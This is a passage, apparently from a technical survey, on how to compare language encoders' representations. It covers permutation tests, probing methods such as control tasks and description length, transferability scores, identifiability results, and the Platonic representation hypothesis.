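The same identity holds for the sums of squares, so Pearson's correlation over all the pairs equals the correlation over the *n* encoders. Ten encoders give 45 pairs but only as much evidence as ten data points. With 45 independent points, a correlation above 0.29 would be significant at the 5% level. With ten, the correlation between two unrelated quantities exceeds 0.29 in absolute value about 40% of the time. *ReSi* marks accuracy correlations as significant in a way consistent with the threshold for 45 independent pairs, so it probably overstates the evidence.

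A permutation test, known in ecology as the Mantel test, avoids the problem by shuffling encoders instead of pairs:

1. Put the distances in one *n* by *n* table and the behavioural differences in another, with the encoders in the same order.
2. Compute the rank correlation over the pairs.
3. Shuffle the order of the encoders in the second table, moving rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation. Repeat this 9,999 times.
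4. Calculate the p-value from these correlations in the same way as for the shuffled baseline.

Each shuffled table keeps the dependence between pairs that share an encoder and removes only the link between vectors and behaviour. Four encoders are too few, because they have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value cannot go below about 0.04. If the collection contains several layers of each model, the shuffle should move whole models and leave their layers in order. The test then shows whether the measure detects differences between models beyond the effect of depth. Mixed-effects regression, which the multi-agent study used, is an alternative when other factors need controlling.

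The complete validation could go as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour that matches the decision. For replacing a search encoder, this might be the share of the top ten documents that stay the same. For replacing an encoder under a classifier, it might be agreement on individual labels.
2. Collect at least ten encoders that differ in the ways that matter in practice. A measure that works across the layers of BERT may not work across encoders from different companies.
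3. Divide the tasks into two sets. Use the first set to choose the measure, layer, pooling, scaling and any penalty.
4. Train the downstream classifiers several times to see how much of the behavioural difference is noise.
5. Compute the similarities on texts like those the application will receive, with enough of them to avoid the small-sample bias.
6. Run the permutation test once, on the tasks in the second set.
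7. Compare the result with simple predictors, such as the difference in size, membership of the same family or the gap on a public benchmark.
8. For each encoder, find the candidate that the measure rates as most similar, and record how much worse it does as a replacement than the best candidate.

Step 3 needs held-out tasks because trying many measures can turn up some that do well by luck. Among 24 measures unrelated to downstream performance, the best would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.3 over 45 independent pairs, assuming the measures' correlations are independent. Holding out some encoders as well, ideally a whole family, would show whether the chosen measure also works for new models.

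Step 4 sets a limit on what any measure can achieve. If half of the variance in the measured differences is noise, even a perfect measure can't be expected to reach a correlation above about 0.71. On RTE, randomness in fine-tuning affects performance so much more than the choice of pretrained BERT does that comparing the pretrained encoders can predict almost none of the difference.

Measures that fit a map between encoders also need testing on cases where the right answer is known. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran such a test on 20 vision models. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's vectors to people's judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial judgements, refitted all 20 models to these, and checked which best predicted new judgements. The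 model that had generated the data predicted best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. The errors were systematic, with some models selected too often and others too rarely. For language encoders, a similar test would generate labels from one encoder's probe and check whether the measure picks out that encoder from the candidates.

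## Comparing encoders by what probes can read from them

Some researchers compare encoders' behaviour directly, because a similarity score computed from vectors alone needs to be checked against behaviour anyway. They train the same small classifiers, called probes, on each encoder's frozen representations to see which properties of a text the probes can predict. This requires labelled texts, but the result is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8 because it shows which properties the two encoders differ on.

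### Probe profiles

A battery of probes covers several properties, including properties of single words, such as part of speech or grammatical relation to another word, and properties of the whole text, such as sentiment. For each property, a researcher trains one probe per encoder, using the same probe design, training texts and procedure for tuning any penalty, and records the probe's accuracy on new texts. The list of an encoder's accuracies is its probe profile.

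Linear probes without a penalty give the three small encoders from the earlier example these profiles:

| Property | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Formality | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A and B have a CKA of 0.9999 but differ on two of the three properties. A and C have the same profile, although sentiment is ten times as strong in C.

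### Equal accuracy with different errors

A profile contains only averages, so two encoders can have the same profile and still fail on different texts. Suppose sentiment probes on three encoders, F, G and H, each label 80 of 100 reviews correctly. The probes on F and G mostly mislabel reviews with negation, while the probe on H mislabels ironic ones.

| Pair | Both right | Only F right | Only the other right | Both wrong | Same label |
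|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 96 |
| F and H | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

If their errors were independent, two probes with 80% accuracy would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the reviews. To correct for this, we subtract 0.68 from the observed agreement and divide by the maximum possible difference, 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. This gives (0.96 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.88 for F and G, and (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32 = −0.25 for F and H. Someone who replaced F with H would see no change in accuracy but would get a different label for 40 reviews. A comparison should therefore report agreement on individual texts as well as accuracy.

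Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Transferred Discrepancy*, turn this disagreement into a measure. For a task with labels *z*, they train a probe on each encoder and average the difference between the two predictions:

$$\text{TD}(X,Y;z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d\big(p_X(x_i),\,p_Y(y_i)\big)$$

Here *p_X* and *p_Y* are the trained probes, and *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the two encoders' vectors for item *i*. For classification, *d* is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, so the measure is the share of items on which the probes disagree.

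They tested it on image networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into either five or two groups. For each grouping, they compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two-group networks were more similar by CKA (0.96, against 0.92 for the five-group networks). But when probes had to tell all ten classes apart, the two-group networks disagreed on 37% of the images and the five-group networks on 21%.

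Part of this gap is probably due to accuracy, since less accurate probes can disagree more often. Probes on the five-group features were about 80% accurate on the ten classes. Two such probes with independent errors would disagree on about 36% of pictures. The observed disagreement was 21%, so the networks shared many of their errors.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned from its labels more than how the encoder organises texts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with labels that have no linguistic meaning. For part of speech, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and give the word that tag wherever it occurs. "Run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can only do well on such labels by recognising each word and memorising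 its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their tests used ELMo, an encoder from 2018 built from recurrent networks. The results below are for its first contextual layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
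| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, the large network had a selectivity of −0.7.

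Selectivity is useful for choosing a probe but less useful for ranking encoders. Probes on ELMo's second layer had lower part-of-speech accuracy (96.6%) than probes on the first, but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so probes on that layer rely on it less. A difference in selectivity between two encoders may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recognise words rather than how well the encoders represent grammar.

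*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a probe that prompts a language model. The probe's 74.48% accuracy on the control task made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

A control probe should be able to use the same shortcut as the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an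 average AUROC margin of 0.28 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.26 in a Qwen model with 7 billion. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Similarly, shuffling sentiment labels among reviews of the same length would test whether a probe on a text encoder detects more than length.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe performs and how much effort it needs. They imagine two people who both have the encoder's vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The message can be shorter when the labels are easier to predict from the vectors.

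The online version of this code sends the labels in blocks. With *K* possible labels, the first *t*₁ labels cost log₂*K* bits each. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its probabilities to encode the next block, and retrain. The total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(z_{t_i+1},\dots,z_{t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\big)$$

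where *θᵢ* are the weights of the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* labels, and *S* is the number of blocks. No encoding of the labels actually takes place, because the probe's log loss gives the length directly.

Take 800 reviews with two sentiment labels. The first 100 labels cost 100 bits with any encoder.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, first encoder | Bits per label, second encoder |
|---|---|---|
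| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 250 | 390 |

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the second encoder needs 140 more bits because its probe needs more labelled reviews to do so. Someone with only 200 labels would notice this difference, which the final accuracy doesn't show.

The alternative to the online code is a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights plus the bits needed to send the labels given those weights. It requires a probe that learns a probability distribution over its weights. The two codes gave similar results in Voita and Titov's tests, and the online code is simpler because it uses an ordinary probe.

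Accuracy was misleading in one of their tests. On ELMo's layer of context-free word vectors, a probe reached 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. Yet encoding the real tags took only 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the real tags always had the shorter code.

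Code length also separates trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly. The table compares ELMo's first contextual layer with the same layer when all weights above the word vectors are random.

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 |
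| Grammatical relation | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic role | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 | 365 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 |

A probe reached 95.7% part-of-speech accuracy without any trained context layers, so a profile needs a random encoder for comparison. Small differences in accuracy can also depend on the random seed. With one seed, ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% and its second 97.31%, but with another, the first scored 97.38% and the second 97.48%. The code lengths of the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds.

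### What an unlimited probe measures

Control tasks and description length both treat a probe's power as something to restrain or charge for. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most powerful probe available. If the aim is to find how much information a representation *R* holds about a label *Z*, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information:

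$$I(Z;R)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid R)\;\ge\;H(Z)-\text{the probe's average log loss}$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and *H*(*Z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Every probe gives a lower bound on the difference between the two, which is the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

This leads to the same difficulty that made Almudévar and Ortega restrict their family of classifiers. An encoder can't add information about a text's label, and it loses none if it gives every text a different vector. *R* then contains exactly as much information about the label as the text does, so a perfect probe would give all such encoders the same profile.

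Pimentel and colleagues also propose a different baseline, a control function *c* that discards part of the representation. Their choice replaces a word's contextual vector with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information that context adds:

$$G=H(Z\mid c(R))-H(Z\mid R)$$

In estimates for 11 languages, a multilingual BERT gave more information about part of speech than fastText word vectors in only five. In English the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, although in theory the gain cannot be negative. The negative value arises because probes learn from limited data and may extract information more easily from a fixed word vector than from a contextual one. BERT gave more information about grammatical relations in every language, but by at most 12%.

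Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although learning a language involves plenty of it. A lookup table with no learned parameters is close to the best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task. But they accept that a representation can make information easier to extract. They call for a precise definition of ease of extraction, and description length is one candidate.

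In practice, encoders differ in how easily information can be extracted from their vectors, so this is usually what matters when comparing them. The best probe is therefore the one most like the classifier that will use the vectors, trained on a similar number of labels, rather than the weakest or strongest probe.

### Is a battery of probes independent of tasks?

Every probe needs labels, so building a battery of probes means choosing which tasks to test. If a battery tests only topic, A and B have identical profiles, and the results don't show that they differ on sentiment. Ding and colleagues raise this objection to Feng's measure, arguing that a small set of probes may miss some differences between two representations. They add that models whose representations have similar probe accuracy on ordinary data often have very different accuracy on unusual data.

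Adding more tasks doesn't lead to a neutral answer either. Feng and colleagues considered regression tasks whose targets are random combinations of two encoders' columns, after giving every direction the same variance. For encoders with *k* columns each, the average squared disagreement between unpenalised linear probes is

$$\frac{2k}{k+2}\,\big(1-R^2_{\text{CCA}}\big)$$

An evenly spread battery of linear tasks therefore reproduces CCA. The earlier results on random targets showed that CKA also corresponds to an average over tasks, but with a different kind of probe. Intrinsic measures thus weight tasks implicitly, while a battery makes the weighting explicit but covers fewer tasks. Guarantees over all linear tasks don't require choosing a weighting, but they include targets that may never be used.

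### Using probes to choose an encoder

A battery would still be useful if its results predicted performance on other tasks. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) tested whether probe accuracies predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. The study used five BERT-like models and 20 damaged copies, made by training four of the five on scrambled Wikipedia text. It ran seven probing tasks, such as detecting tense or the depth of a sentence's parse tree, on each of 12 layers, which gave 84 accuracies per model. A linear regression then predicted each model's fine-tuned score on six GLUE tasks from only three of these accuracies.

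| Task | Reduction in prediction error, compared with random features |
|---|---|
| RTE | 42% |
| MRPC | 48% |
| SST-2 | 73% |
| CoLA | 76% |
| QQP | 77% |
| QNLI | 81% |

These figures are probably too optimistic. For each task, Zhu and colleagues tried every combination of three accuracies and reported the best. There are 95,284 combinations and only 25 models, so some would fit well by luck, even with cross-validation. They didn't run the same search for the random baseline. Without such a search, using the accuracies from all 12 layers of a single probing task reduced the error by 38% to 43% on average across the GLUE tasks. The damaged copies also make prediction easier than it would be for someone choosing between five undamaged models, since damage can lower both probe accuracy and fine-tuned performance.

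The method takes little compute, though. Probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours, while fine-tuning on all six tasks took about 30 GPU hours by the paper's estimate.

Transferability scores use labels from the target task itself. LogME, the best-tested one for text encoders, asks how probable the labels are under a linear model, averaged over all possible weights. It assumes that the weights and the errors follow normal distributions with mean zero. For a column of labels *z* and a table of vectors *X*, the score is

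$$\text{LogME}=\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\frac1n\log\mathcal N\!\left(z;\;0,\;\tfrac1\alpha XX^\top+\tfrac1\beta I\right)$$

Here 1/*α* is the variance of the weights and 1/*β* is the variance of the errors. Averaging over weights guards against overfitting, because an encoder scores low if only a few unusual weight settings fit the labels. Averaging also favours encoders that encode the label in a strong direction. For sentiment, LogME would score C above A, although unpenalised probes are equally accurate on both.

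*Evidence > Intuition* (Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2022) used LogME to rank seven encoders on ten tasks, including topic classification, MNLI and finding names in text. The experiments varied the pooling and whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned, and LogME correlated positively with final performance in 30 of the 32 set-ups. With frozen encoders and averaged token vectors, Pearson's correlation exceeded 0.8 on eight of the ten tasks. Full fine-tuning generally weakened the correlation, as one would expect, because LogME is computed before fine-tuning changes the encoder.

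LogME's rankings of the encoders had a rank correlation with the results above 0.41 in 20 of the 32 set-ups. A correlation of 0.41 corresponds to picking the better encoder 71% of the time. The paper uses this 71% as its headline figure, but it is a level LogME exceeded in most set-ups, not its average success rate. Twelve language-processing practitioners who ranked the same encoders did worse, and their rankings correlated negatively with the results three times as often as LogME's.

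### Quality scores without labels

Other scores need no labels at all. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, study seven of them, several based on the entropy of a representation's variance:

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

where *λᵢ* are the squared singular values. Entropy is high when variance spreads over many directions and low when a few dominate. Other scores measure how sharply the vectors turn from one token to the next, or how little they change when someone introduces typing errors.

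Skean and colleagues also tested every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Using the test results to choose the best layer inflates the gain somewhat, but the finding is still a reason not to compare encoders only by their final layers.

Entropy is not a reliable guide to the best layer, because a user would need to know in advance whether higher entropy goes with better or worse performance. Skean and colleagues derive a bound that links higher entropy to representations that are more robust to small changes in the text. But *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found that higher entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama3-8B went with worse performance on the MMLU exam (a correlation of −0.43).

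Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, tested label-free scores on 25 embedding models and 30 MTEB tasks. All three of their scores correlated positively with performance. The best one measures how far the main directions of variance rotate between a model's input and its last layer. It takes the *r* strongest components at each end, finds the angles *θᵢ* between the two sets of directions, and computes

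$$d_{0,L}=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\dots+\theta_r^2}$$

*r* is the number of components needed to explain 95% of the last layer's variance, so it differs between models. The largest possible distance is (π/2)√*r*, or 7.9 for 25 components and 15.7 for 100. A model can therefore score higher just because its variance is spread across more components, which complicates the comparison. The panel also includes 13 models built on BERT-like encoders and 12 built on autoregressive ones, so a score that separates the two designs would correlate with performance if one design generally did better.

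Even a perfect quality score wouldn't measure similarity, because two encoders can be equally good, or equally spread out, and have nothing else in common. For example, encoders A, B and C all have an entropy of 0.056 because each has one strong and one faint column, whatever those columns represent.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe shows that someone could read a property from a representation, but not that the model itself uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) designed a test for this in *Amnesic Probing*, which removes a property and checks whether the model's behaviour changes:

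1. Train a linear probe for the property and find the direction *w* it reads, scaled to length one.
2. Remove that direction from every vector by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*w*)*w*.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions change.
5. Compare this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

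The last step matters because deleting enough directions will damage any model. Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT's word predictions, removing properties such as part of speech and grammatical relations. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was not a good guide to how much removing that property affected the predictions.

Removing one property may also remove others that correlate with it, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model was using the property being tested. Linear removal also misses information that is encoded nonlinearly. For example, no linear probe can read sentiment from encoder B, so the procedure would remove nothing, but a classifier that multiplies B's columns could still recover the sentiment.

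The test can separate encoders that have identical probe profiles. Linear probes recover sentiment perfectly from both A and C. Suppose a search engine uses one of these encoders to return each text's nearest neighbour. Removing sentiment from A changes none of the results, because A's strong topic column already determines them. Removing it from C changes every result from a text with the same sentiment to one on the same topic.

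## Whether similar behaviour implies similar representations

Researchers use similarity scores and probes to predict behaviour from representations, but they may also want to infer similar representations from similar behaviour. For example, a company that trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs might hope that the two models' representations will match too. Whether they must match depends on how closely the outputs agree and which layer the company examines.

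### Identical probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that exact agreement forces a linear match at the last layer. Their theorem covers models that compute the probability of a label or token *y* for a text *x* as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Here *f(x)* is the text's last-layer vector of *M* numbers, and *g(y)* is the output layer's vector for *y*. Ordinary classifiers, BERT's word prediction and autoregressive language models all have this form.

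The theorem needs a diversity condition, which is that the differences between output vectors span all *M* directions. This takes at least *M* + 1 labels. The proof is short:

1. Pick labels *y₀*, …, *y_M* that satisfy the condition. In the logarithm of *p(yᵢ | x)*/*p(y₀ | x)* the denominators cancel, leaving (*g(yᵢ)* − *g(y₀)*)·*f(x)*.
2. A second model with the same probabilities has the same log ratios, so its own vectors *f′* and *g′* must give the same *M* numbers.
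3. Collect the differences between output vectors as the columns of *L* for the first model and *L′* for the second. Then *L*ᵀ*f(x)* = *L′*ᵀ*f′(x)* for every text.
4. Under the diversity condition both matrices are invertible, so *f(x)* = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L′*ᵀ*f′(x)*. The matrix doesn't depend on *x*, so one invertible linear map connects the two models on all texts.

Lee and Kondor's later theorem starts from equal output scores, whereas this one needs only equal probabilities.

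Representations that match up to a linear map can differ by any amount of stretching. Encoders A and C from the earlier example are linear maps of each other and would give identical probabilities with suitable output layers, yet their CKA is 0.02. Identical outputs therefore guarantee a CCA of 1, but not a high CKA or the same nearest neighbours.

The diversity condition, like Lee and Kondor's rank condition, is easy for a language model to meet but fails for a two-label sentiment classifier on a wide encoder. Two such classifiers can give identical probabilities even when their encoders' CKA is close to zero.

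*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows what remains fixed without the diversity condition. Some directions of a text's vector have no effect on the probabilities. If we project them out, the two models have the same number of directions left, even when their widths differ, and an invertible linear map connects what remains. The discarded parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

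Suppose a linear probe on a model's vector for a text can reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if the text were followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" The same kind of probe works on every model with the same next-token distribution if the probe uses only directions that affect next-token probabilities and the model's answer depends linearly on the text's vector in those directions. Otherwise, it may work on one model and fail on another.

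Two separately trained models never have exactly the same distribution, so the theorems describe a limiting case. Roeder and colleagues tested how close real models come to this case by comparing four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers were, as measured by SVCCA. This agrees with Gorbett and Jana's finding that affine maps between language models work only near the output. But the original theorem doesn't strictly apply to these four models, because they differ in width as well as in their predictions.

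### Nearly identical probabilities

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that models with nearly equal probabilities need not have representations that nearly match under a linear map. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log probability between two models, weighting each label by its probability under the first.

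A small version of their construction has four topics and two-dimensional vectors. The first model puts football texts at (1, 0), cooking at (0, 1), politics at (−1, 0) and travel at (0, −1). The second model swaps the positions of cooking and politics. In both models, each topic's output vector has length *ρ* and points the same way as the vectors for its texts.

A football text then has a score of *ρ* for football, 0 for the two neighbouring topics and −*ρ* for the opposite one. As *ρ* grows, the probability that each model gives the right topic approaches 1, and the models differ only in how they divide the remainder.

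| Length *ρ* | Probability of the right topic | KL divergence | Mean CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because football and politics are opposite each other in the first model and at right angles in the second. In a more extreme simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, raising the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

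The difference matters when someone reuses the vectors for a new task, such as one that groups football with cooking and politics with travel. A linear probe on the first model can classify every text correctly. In the second model, each group's two topics lie on opposite sides of the origin, so no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy if the topics are equally common.

Trained networks can also perform similarly while having different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional last layers. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well but did not assign nearly equal probabilities. Fitting ten classes into two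 dimensions also allows unusually many arrangements.

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a distance in which improbable labels count fully. Its main part is

$$\max_y\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

where *ψ(y)* is the standard deviation, across texts, of the log ratio between label *y* and a reference label. A similar term compares texts across labels. In the four-topic example, the disagreement in log probability grows with *ρ*, but so does *ψ*, so making the models more confident doesn't hide the difference. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation this distance stayed at about 1.32 throughout.

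If the distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2*Mε*. This dissimilarity is one minus the average covariance between matched directions, computed after multiplying each model's vectors by its *L*ᵀ and standardising the result. Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when *ε* is below 1/(2*M*), or 0.00065 for 768 columns. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

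These results show what can happen, but training may favour more similar solutions. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, wider networks had distributions that were closer under the new distance, and their representations were more similar. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines a version of identifiability that tolerates small errors and reports that off-the-shelf pretrained models approximately satisfy it.

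### Hidden layers have more freedom

The theorems above concern the last layer, which feeds directly into the output layer. For earlier layers, *Not all solutions are created equal* analyses networks with two linear layers exactly. These networks compute *W₂W₁x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W₁* with *QW₁* and *W₂* with *W₂Q*⁻¹ changes the hidden vectors from *W₁x* to *QW₁x* but leaves every output unchanged.

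Take two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a network that must return them unchanged. The simplest solution sets both weight matrices to the identity. Now apply

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden vectors become (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the second layer turns them back into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table of dot products between the two inputs changes as follows:

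$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine similarity of the two inputs rises from 0 to 0.95, although the network computes the same function.

The paper divides the weights that fit the training data optimally into a general class and three more restricted ones:

| Solution | Extra requirement | Is the table of dot products unique? |
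|---|---|---|
| General | None | No |
| Least squares | Smallest product *W₂W₁* | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest hidden vectors and second-layer weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest weights in both layers | Yes |

"Smallest" refers to the sum of squared entries. In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the hidden vectors up to rotation or reflection, and the paper calls such representations task-specific. The two classes generally have different tables, so two networks that compute the same function can have an imperfect similarity score even when both have task-specific representations.

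Noise in the inputs can't explain why a network would have a task-specific representation. Input noise *ξ* changes the output by *W₂W₁ξ*, which depends only on the product of the weights, and *Q* doesn't affect that product. The same applies to error on new data. Both can favour one function over another, but not one hidden representation over another that leads to the same function.

Noise in the weights can. If independent noise with variance *σ*² disturbs every weight, the expected squared error grows with the size of the hidden vectors and of the second-layer weights. In the example it is 4*σ*² for the identity solution and 14*σ*² after applying *Q*, plus a term in *σ*⁴ that is the same for both. More generally, if *Q* has singular values *s₁* and *s₂*, the error is

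$$\sigma^2\left(s_1^2+\frac1{s_1^2}+s_2^2+\frac1{s_2^2}\right)$$

plus that same term. This is smallest when both singular values are 1, which makes *Q* a rotation or reflection and leaves all dot products unchanged. Robustness to noise in the weights therefore selects solutions with one particular table of dot products. The paper proves this for two-layer linear networks in general, where the robust solutions are those with minimum representation norm.

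Nonlinear networks allow fewer exact changes of this kind, but their hidden representations can still vary a lot. In one of the paper's experiments, a network with 1,024 hidden units learned to recognise handwritten digits. Its hidden vectors for 1,024 images were then altered until together they formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted labels stayed the same on the whole training set. A separate test kept the outputs exactly the same by adding units that the next layer ignores, duplicating units or rescaling them. Noise in the weights harmed the altered networks more than the originals, though duplicated units averaged out some of the noise.

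These experiments don't show which solutions a large language model reaches in training. Penalties on large weights would favour task-specific solutions, and the digit network had a task-specific representation when it started from small weights. This is one reason separately trained networks might resemble each other, but it comes from how training works rather than from their similar behaviour.

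### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect this even when one model learns from images and another from text.

They offer three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and training is biased towards simple solutions. They also analyse an idealised world in which images and texts are one-to-one records of the same events. Certain contrastive encoders learn vectors whose dot products equal the pointwise mutual information of two observations (how much more often they occur together than chance would predict), plus a constant. One-to-one records have the same co-occurrence statistics,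 so the image and text encoders have the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their CKA would be 1 in this idealised world.

The evidence shows much less similarity than a CKA of 1 would. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. The highest scores were about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

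Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned more closely with vision models. Alignment with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also rose with scores on Hellaswag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Hellaswag the relation was roughly linear. Larger models with more training tend to do better on all these measures, so the correlation doesn't show that alignment causes better performance, or that alignment would help choose between two equally large models.

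The trend also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is a reasonable defence of neighbour overlap, but under the idealised argument all the dot products should match, including those between unrelated things.

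Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, survey related findings in vision, language, speech and neuroscience. They find many regularities across models, but the open problems they list include the limits of convergence between kinds of data and the lack of robust evaluation standards.

### Rescoring against a shuffled baseline

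Larger language models have wider vectors and more layers, and both raise the score that unrelated models get by chance. Some of the models in this experiment have vectors with eight times as many dimensions as there are image–caption pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore rescored 204 pairs of vision and language models against a baseline in which the images and captions were shuffled, and they repeated the search for the best layers in each shuffle. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' capability.

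| Measure | Before rescoring | After rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Using CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, they also found no alignment in the distances between nearby items. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A comparison of video encoders with language models gave a similar pattern, but neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the two largest video encoders.

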